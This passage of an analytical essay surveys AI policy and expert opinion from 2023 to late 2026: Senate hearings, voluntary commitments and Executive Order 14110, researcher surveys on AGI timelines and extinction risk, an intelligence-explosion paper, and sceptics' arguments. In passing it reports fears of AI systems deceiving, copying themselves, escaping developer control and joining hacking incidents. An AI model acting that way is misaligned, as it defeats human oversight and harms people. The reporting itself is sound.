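Using the products convinced many people who had never followed AI research. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing on 16 May by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written for him. Senator Josh Hawley said they could not have held such a hearing a year earlier (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Hendrycks said that after ChatGPT many academics also expected very advanced AI substantially sooner. In surveys of AI researchers, the estimated date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer in a single year (Anderljung and Korinek 2024, *Frontier AI Regulation*).

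But trying a chatbot does not directly lead people to worry about extinction. The senators talked mostly about faked voices, elections, jobs, song rights and local newspapers. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Pressed on this, Altman said that his industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not mention extinction until he signed the statement two weeks later.

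Eminent scientists did more than AI products to get governments to discuss the risk of human extinction. Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world, so it was hard to dismiss their worry as ignorance of the technology. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, read the extinction statement aloud in a speech. The British government chose Bengio to lead the international report on the science of AI safety, which countries at the Bletchley summit had agreed to support.

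The scientists cannot have started the political interest, however. Before the extinction statement, Biden and Vice President Harris had met the heads of four AI companies in early May, and the Senate had held its hearing. It seems more likely that AI products first drew politicians' attention, and the scientists then changed what politicians worried about.

Governments also feared acting too late, for reasons that had little to do with forecasts. Several senators regretted that Congress had left social media companies alone. Chris Coons said the country must not be as slow with generative AI, because the consequences would be greater "by orders of magnitudes". Others worried about foreign rivals. Blumenthal complained that Europe was ahead on AI law and said the United States needed to lead, and Lindsey Graham warned that no international body would work unless it dealt with China.

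Such fears can make a government act even if it has no opinion on transformative AI, but they do not reliably lead to stricter rules. A country that fears a rival may regulate early to set the world's standards, or regulate lightly so that its own companies win.

The order of events suggests that products such as ChatGPT set off much of the rest, since they alarmed both scientists and politicians. This can't be confirmed, because we can't know how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT.

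### Companies that asked for regulation

Senator Dick Durbin called the May hearing historic, saying he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But the companies did not all ask for the same thing.

When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, with tests for abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping its developer's control. Marcus thought AGI might be fifty years away, but he still proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one US regulators require for new drugs, and an agency that could recall a product afterwards.

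Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections, but no new agency. When Graham asked her whether AI was a transformative technology, she said it certainly was. He could not understand how she could then think existing regulators were enough. She thought a new agency might delay action on present risks and that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields.

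Four senators, Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The companies' requests probably made this easier, because senators did not face the usual resistance. But such requests are not enough to produce a law. Coons pointed out that Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law that companies had been asking for.

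Critics accused large AI developers of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its own interests. They said these companies wanted licensing because they could afford the tests, lawyers and paperwork, while start-ups and people who release models openly could not. Andrew Ng, who had made the Mars comparison, said in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models.

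Some evidence supports the charge. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for future systems approaching AGI, not for what models could do then, so his proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its draft AI Act, a law that would affect the company much sooner. Korinek, who supports regulation, warned at Brookings that it could create barriers to entry and entrench existing firms.

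Altman replied that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft (GeekWire, 2023). He told senators that small companies, researchers and open-source developers should face lighter rules. To separate the two groups, he suggested either a threshold of computing power, which would be easy to measure, or a list of dangerous capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate. His examples of such capabilities were manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

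This only partly answers the charge. A small company would be exempt while it lagged behind, but would need a licence once it was ready to compete with OpenAI. Anderljung and Korinek concede that such rules may concentrate the market, and suggest subsidies for smaller companies and stronger antitrust enforcement. They also note that training a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which already keeps most competitors out.

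A company may also want regulation for an honest reason. Hendrycks described a collective action problem in which every developer would prefer to spend more time on safety, but any that does so alone falls behind less careful rivals. A rule that applied to all of them would solve this. A company worried about safety and a cynical one could make the same request, so it is impossible to distinguish them by their testimony. Which bills a company supports once they include deadlines and penalties is better evidence of its motives.

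The charge is also weaker against the scientists. Hinton had left his job at Google, and most of the professors who signed had no AI company to protect. Even where the motive is suspect, it affects only how far we should trust the speaker, not whether the risk is real.

### What became of the American measures

The first measures the White House announced were voluntary. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the July announcement, lists eight promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies would:

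- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- help outsiders find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- publish their systems' capabilities and limitations;
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
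- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitment to test models doesn't set a standard they must meet, so a company could find a danger, publish it and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments. The list also sets no deadlines or penalties. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM and Nvidia, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

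Executive Order 14110 went further by creating a legal duty. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national security, to require developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe their plans, how they would protect the model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. No one had yet trained a model with that much computing power, so the duty applied to the next generation of models.

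The order did not require anyone to get permission. Anderljung and Korinek observed that if the Commerce Department learned a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear how the government could stop it. Biden had created something close to the registration Hadfield wanted, but without the licensing Altman had proposed in May.

Any president can revoke an executive order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever hindered that goal. A reason for removing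 Biden's order was the fear of falling behind, which had also helped to produce the measures of 2023.

Congress did not replace it. Lieu's bill for an expert commission did not pass, and neither did any bill to create the agency that four senators had supported in May 2023. The companies' commitments remained voluntary, so they created no legal duty for Trump to repeal.

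## What AI researchers and forecasters believe

The texts of 2023 show what people were willing to sign jointly, but not how many AI researchers hold such beliefs or how firmly. Finding that out requires surveying researchers individually. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times since 2016. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI venues when machines will reach human-level abilities and how good or bad the results may be.

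AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

### When machines could do every task

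Each respondent gives several points on a probability curve for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's "every task" standard, for instance the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines could do all occupations |
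|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI dates come from Portfolio. Grace and colleagues put the 2022 date a year later, at 2060.

The combined forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The forecast date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

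Changes in wording cannot explain the shift, because the 2023 questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Changes in who answered might explain some of it. The first two rounds drew on only two conferences, and many people who published in 2023 had entered the field after the first survey. But a different mix of people seems unlikely to have produced most of the shift in a single year.

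The forecast date has moved so much that it is a poor basis for planning. In 2016, researchers expected such a machine in 2061, but within eight years researchers in the same field expected it in 2042. That date may well move too, because the people who gave it had not seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026.

### Tasks and occupations

The last column of the table shows a larger problem for anyone who wants to quote a single date. In the latest round, respondents asked when machines could do every occupation gave a combined date 56 years later than those asked about every task. A politician could hear from the same survey that experts expect human-level machines in 2042 or full automation in 2098.

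The midpoint of the two dates would answer neither question, but the surveys still support two conclusions. The first is that researchers' forecasts have moved earlier on both questions. Since 2022 the date for occupations has come 66 years closer, and the gap between the two dates has fallen from about 105 years to 56. Question wording that made every forecast too late or too early would not by itself produce that change.

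The two questions produced closer dates for the early years, which matter most to a planner. In the 2023 round, the chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027, and the chance that all occupations could be automated reached 10% in 2037. The gap was ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark. The occupation question made the wait roughly four times as long at both marks, but the wait for a 10% chance was still fairly short. A government that prepares for events with a 10% chance would have had to start within about fifteen years on either wording.

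### The chance of disaster

Respondents also estimate the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

Opinion probably changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, 51% did so when the team pooled three versions. That share may therefore have grown by about 13 percentage points, or hardly at all.

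Some critics suspected that the 5% figure came from one oddly worded question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, out of four versions in all. In 2023 the median was 10% on one version and 5% on the others. Wording therefore changes answers about extinction much less than answers about dates.

The answers do not always fit together well. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mocked respondents for giving only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. In his view, a machine that beats people at everything, and is built so differently from them, is vastly better from the first day. The low figure suggests that many respondents gave rough impressions without working out what one answer implied for the next, though it isn't strictly a contradiction, since HLMI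 has to beat human workers only by some margin.

Most AI researchers are not confident about whether AI's outcomes will be good or bad. Among respondents to a 2023 survey who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Researchers who assign a real probability to extinction do not necessarily worry about it most. In the latest round, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might reasonably worry more about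 faked videos, because those already exist.

### Who answers and who does not

Nine out of ten researchers AI Impacts invited did not take part in its survey. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers, the results overstate how worried researchers are.

The possible error is large but limited. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar amount to about 760 published researchers, whatever the others think. If only a quarter of those who ignored the invitation would have agreed with them, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%, which is still a sizeable minority.

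In 2023 the team compared response rates and found them similar across most groups of researchers. This comparison can reveal whether a sample has too many students or too few professors, but not whether worried people were more likely to reply, since nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't. Sarma and colleagues note that surveying AI researchers may also bias the results by overrepresenting people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

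Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, and including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

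Anthropic ran this study itself and compared the employees with the public, not with other researchers. The study also cannot show why the employees expect so much. Their experience may be one reason, since they use the newest models every day and 59% of them say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the American adults who use AI at work. But people who expected rapid progress were also more likely to join an AI company.

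### A standing panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answers new questions every few months. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the questions concern the next year or two, so the institute can check those answers, but it can't yet check a forecast for 2042.

In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. These dates are later than the latest AI Impacts date for HLMI, perhaps partly because the institute asks about a commercial system that exists at a limited cost, while AI Impacts tells respondents to consider only what is feasible. The heads of the leading AI companies expect human-level AI much sooner, between 2026 and 2029, according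 to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a summary of the panel's earlier results.

Experts again disagreed more widely than the averages suggest. For example, when asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the top quarter of experts said 50% and the bottom quarter said 10%.

The panel's short-run forecasts suggest that its experts are too cautious. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the record would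 pass eight hours in September 2027. The median expert must therefore have expected progress to slow sharply soon after the end of 2026.

Although superforecasters have less to gain professionally from AI than the experts do, they expected the eight-hour mark in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The public expected it in 2037. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, a forecaster can underestimate benchmark results and still be right about AGI, because a model may do well on tests long before firms can use it to replace a skilled professional.

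One of the panel's best-known results was misreported. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, and the claim spread that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" one. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would later say that this scenario matched reality most closely. If every expert felt sure that progress would be moderate, but expected about a quarter of their colleagues to describe it as rapid, the average answer would be about 25% even though nobody believed in the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report after a pseudonymous critic called titotal pointed out the problem, according to a comment under the launch post *Introducing LEAP*.

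The institute also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, together with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the economists gave, on average, a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI could do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. They gave a 47% chance of moderate progress, in which AI could run semi-autonomous laboratories and complete complex projects under supervision.

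Even the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario look mild to anyone who expects an industrial revolution. In that scenario, they expected the share of Americans working or looking for work to fall from about 61.9% to 59.3% by 2030. An AI researcher might find it hard to believe that machines could act like chief executives and barely shrink the labour force. The economists presumably expect firms to adjust slowly.

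### Catastrophe within five years

AI Impacts' main question on extinction has no deadline, and a politician may find such a risk hard to act on. In late 2025, two groups at MIT asked 272 experts about the next five years in a three-round Delphi study. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more.

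The study's thresholds for catastrophe include a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, which are very unequal harms. Hurricane Katrina cost the United States more than $100 billion in 2005 without threatening civilisation. An expert who expects AI-assisted fraud or a cyberattack to cost that much but kill nobody would give the same answer as one who expects an engineered pandemic. A 10% chance of catastrophe in this study is therefore a much weaker claim than a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, even though the study's deadline is closer.

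The experts also judged each risk separately, so their estimates don't give a single chance of catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless told readers that the experts saw a 10% chance that AI could cause catastrophic harm within five years unless the world introduces more safeguards. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, and 10% if they could only happen all together. The risks overlap, since an AI-assisted cyberattack could count under misuse, dangerous capabilities and competition between companies, so the overall figure could lie almost anywhere between the two.

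According to NDTV, the experts worried most about AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or copying themselves, and about people using AI to develop weapons. Concentration of power, false information and the race between developers also ranked high. But the experts remained split over which risks matter most. This split is more informative than disagreement in an ordinary survey because the study used the Delphi method, so participants had seen each other's reasons and still did not converge. But where they did agree, some may have gone along with the group without being persuaded.

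### Whether present methods are enough

Some researchers who think AGI is possible doubt that today's techniques will lead to it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Seventy-six percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

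The question was about one route to AGI, and a respondent could reject that route while expecting researchers to find another within ten years. The result therefore does not show that respondents doubt AGI in general, though people often quote it that way. The survey also predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

A newer and much weaker poll suggests that many researchers do combine these views. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people online who had published or contributed to AI or machine learning research. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Only 3.9% thought it could not be built. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range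 of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

With 103 respondents and no known response rate, the poll is weak evidence of the exact share of researchers who hold each view. It does show that the old disagreement over definitions has changed. Researchers used to argue about when AGI would come, and now nearly a quarter of this small group think it is already here, while others using the same definition expect it to take decades.

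### The paper on an intelligence explosion

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al.), published on 28 September 2026, argues that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.

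Their argument starts from the fact that only thousands of researchers develop the most advanced AI models today. A company can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, so a system as good as those researchers could add the equivalent of millions more. The copies would help build better systems, which would then do better research. I. J. Good made the same argument in 1965, but the new paper can point to evidence that the process has begun. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure.

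Whether progress would explode depends on whether AI adds research labour faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose that the first doubling of AI ability takes twelve months, and that each doubling makes research go twice as fast. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and later ones keep getting shorter. If every doubling needs three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows down even though machines do all the research.

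Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome these frictions, but they accept that it might not. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists the obstacles they name: limited computing hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research. Hardware may be the most serious, since even a million automated researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

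Signing the paper meant agreeing to more than signing the 22-word sentence of 2023 did. The paper describes a mechanism and names three kinds of risk: dangers that arrive faster than society can adapt, loss of human control, and an extreme concentration of power. It also gives a rough timeline for one step. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the 22 authors think AI could automate most months-long AI research projects within two years. But the main claim is about what could happen, and agreeing to it does not commit an author to any particular probability. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit their employers.

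A paper also cannot show how many other researchers agree with it, because its authors chose to take part. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI Impacts put an argument for an intelligence explosion to researchers in 2016. Half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely.

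Opinion may have shifted since then, at least among prominent researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, held in August and September 2025, from the leading companies and from universities such as Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but not on when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Because the sample was small and chosen for prominence, the study is better evidence of how these researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

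### How far the beliefs are shared

Researchers come closest to consensus on the first of the five claims that people tend to bundle together, that transformative AI is possible. Very few of those surveyed now say that it can never exist. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, however, gave a 20% chance that AGI, as the institute defines it, will not arrive this century.

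Most of the evidence also supports the second claim, if it means a substantial chance within ten or twenty years rather than a prediction. The panel's experts, who are among the more cautious groups, still put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%. Researchers disagree on the date. Estimates of when the chance reaches 50% range from the next few years to the end of the century, depending on the group and the question.

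Experts fairly broadly agree that AI's effects will be very large, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. Sarma and colleagues report that the institute's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That sounds more like electricity than the industrial revolution, so many experts may accept that AI will be transformative in the ordinary sense but not that it will be radically transformative. The economists' labour forecasts also support this reading.

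Researchers agree that the chance of AI causing a catastrophe is not negligible, but they disagree about how large it is. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey split about evenly over whether extinction or something comparable has at least a 10% chance. The MIT study found wider support for a 10% chance, but only under a definition of catastrophe that includes expensive accidents. People who agree that AI could do terrible damage also disagree about whether to fear false information, weapons, concentrated power or machines that escape control, which would each call for different precautions.

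These surveys offer the least support for the claim that governments need new rules now. Most of their questions are about forecasts, and when AI Impacts asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose faster and 34% chose slower.

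## Those who reject the premise, and how their case stands

Surveys can count the experts who doubt that AGI is near, but these experts have very different reasons. Some expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but slowly. Some think language models cannot lead to general intelligence, and some economists expect only small gains from AI. Others object to the warnings about AI, which they think help the companies that issue them. Evidence about what AI can do may refute one of these positions without affecting the others.

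### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known alternative to forecasts of imminent superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A technology reaches society in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, and people then adopt the products and change how they work.
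2. Each stage has its own speed limit, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.
3. Methods can therefore improve very fast while the economic and social effects still take decades.
4. Slow change lets people stay in control, and more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.
5. Governments should try to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal, because the likely dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

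Electricity is their main precedent. Factories took about forty years to gain much from it, because their owners had to reorganise production around electric motors.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" and put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. That is Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI, so Narayanan agrees with the people he is usually contrasted with about the size of the effects. He said his framework holds unless some break with the past, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, makes future effects unlike earlier ones.

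*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of the essay's theses, including slow adoption and the speed limits. The pace of adoption depends largely on what firms would be adopting. Factories had to reorganise around the electric motor, but an AI that learned as well as the best people could fit into existing procedures, as a new employee does. Until such an AI exists, the history of electricity seems a reasonable guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI.

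Programming is the best test so far because programmers adopted AI early. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that at many companies AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

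Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and every piece of code needs the same amount of other work. Even if writing code took no time, output could only double. An eightfold rise means the other work also became quicker, or much of the extra code is worth less. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what the eightfold figure implies for the speed of research, but others at METR disagree with him.

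Outside the AI companies, the effects look even smaller. In Anthropic's survey, the company's employees were far more likely than other Americans who use AI at work to report saving a lot of time. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts a gap like this, but the gap would also appear if the rest of the economy were a year or two behind.

Slow adoption on average can also hide sudden change in particular firms or industries. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an essay on an economics blog, cites research on electrification and computerised machinery showing that firms adopted each technology once it was useful enough to pay for itself, and that their productivity then rose quickly. An industry that has barely changed may therefore be just short of that point.

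### What language models lack

Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, accepts that machines will one day match people but thinks language models will not achieve this. Text leaves out most of what children learn by watching and handling things. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. He argues that a model trained on text represents the world's behavior poorly, so it cannot plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

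He also makes a mathematical objection. A language model writes one token, or roughly one word, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1%. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct them. Developers have since trained models to check and revise their own work, so the second assumption no longer holds.

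Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who testified to the Senate in 2023, focuses on reliability. Neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but can fail badly on others. He argues that more data and computing power will not solve this problem, because no training set can include every unusual case. He wants to combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

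Capability has risen much faster than either argument implies. The economics blog's essay quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By autumn 2026, he says, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. In November an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. Nobody had verified that proof when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported it.

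Mathematics suits these systems because a computer can often check an answer, which lets a model practise thousands of times. Marcus's complaint is stronger where answers are hard to check. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a February 2026 paper that proposed measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

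The Centre for Future Generations argues that a model's best performance matters more than its worst, since people can choose to use it only where it excels. That is true of predicting protein shapes, but less true of an agent that controls a company's payments, where one bad failure may cost more than many successes earn.

Today's leading systems are more than language models, because they also run programs and search the web. Marcus counts this as a step towards the hybrids he recommended, so better results may show that he was too pessimistic even if his theory is right. Regulators have little need to settle that dispute, because the danger depends on what the whole system can do.

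### Whom the warnings serve

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued since 2021 that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string together likely words without understanding them. They argue that a model has no aims and that people are responsible for any harm it does. They also say that companies use writers' work without consent, underpay the workers who label their data and sell biased systems, and that calling the product a dangerous mind makes it sound powerful and shifts blame from the company to the machine. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors responded to the 2023 pause letter by calling instead for rules that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

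In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects even Narayanan and Kapoor's label. A legal scholar reviewing their work on the website Jotwell is more sympathetic, but points out that their argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

The charge that warnings serve the companies is plausible but hard to test, because the same statement can be both a safety disclosure and good advertising. In autumn 2026, for example, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a newsletter essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that AI might imminently make its progress "dramatically" faster.

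But in the same months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A company that only wanted to sell more AI would have had reason to side with Huang, although a leading company might also gain if its rivals slowed down.

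It has also become harder to separate present harm from future danger. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous AI agents. In 2023, it was mostly people who feared superintelligence who worried that an AI system might break into computers on its own. Now people who care only about harm that has already happened have reason to worry about it too.

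### Small gains

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He reckoned that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, early chatbots had saved about 27% of the labour in a task, or 14.4% of its full cost once equipment and buildings are counted. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. He thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had covered fairly easy tasks.

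Faster adoption alone would raise the gain to only about 2.9%, even if firms automated every task in the 20% with the same saving. To bring about anything like an industrial revolution, AI would have to make tasks far cheaper, spread to many more of them, or speed up science. Acemoglu doubted that AI would produce revolutionary discoveries within ten years and left them out of his estimate.

Acemoglu's data came from the models of 2022 and 2023, so the share of tasks he used is probably too low for the systems of 2026. But better models do not automatically produce more output, and the software companies Narayanan describes give Acemoglu some support.

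The two sides also tend to look at different evidence. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, observes that people who think AI is a normal technology, himself included, prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to bring unlimited prosperity or disaster listen to people in the industry. Both can be accurate, because test scores measure capability, while output and wages measure social effect.

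### Officials after GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people who had expected a much more capable model. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that month that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models had similar capabilities and none was pulling away from the rest. Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

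The release of GPT-5 nudged some readers towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. The next month, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned these readers that they might not have understood it. The theory is about how slowly society absorbs a technology, so one disappointing model hardly supports it.

Sacks was right about the clustering, which continued. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that in November 2026 OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another. But companies can be level while all advancing quickly, and comparisons of released models leave out those that companies keep for internal use.

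By November 2026 President Trump had started using "super intelligence" as his own term for AI, but he still opposed restraint and had rejected Amodei's call to slow down.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

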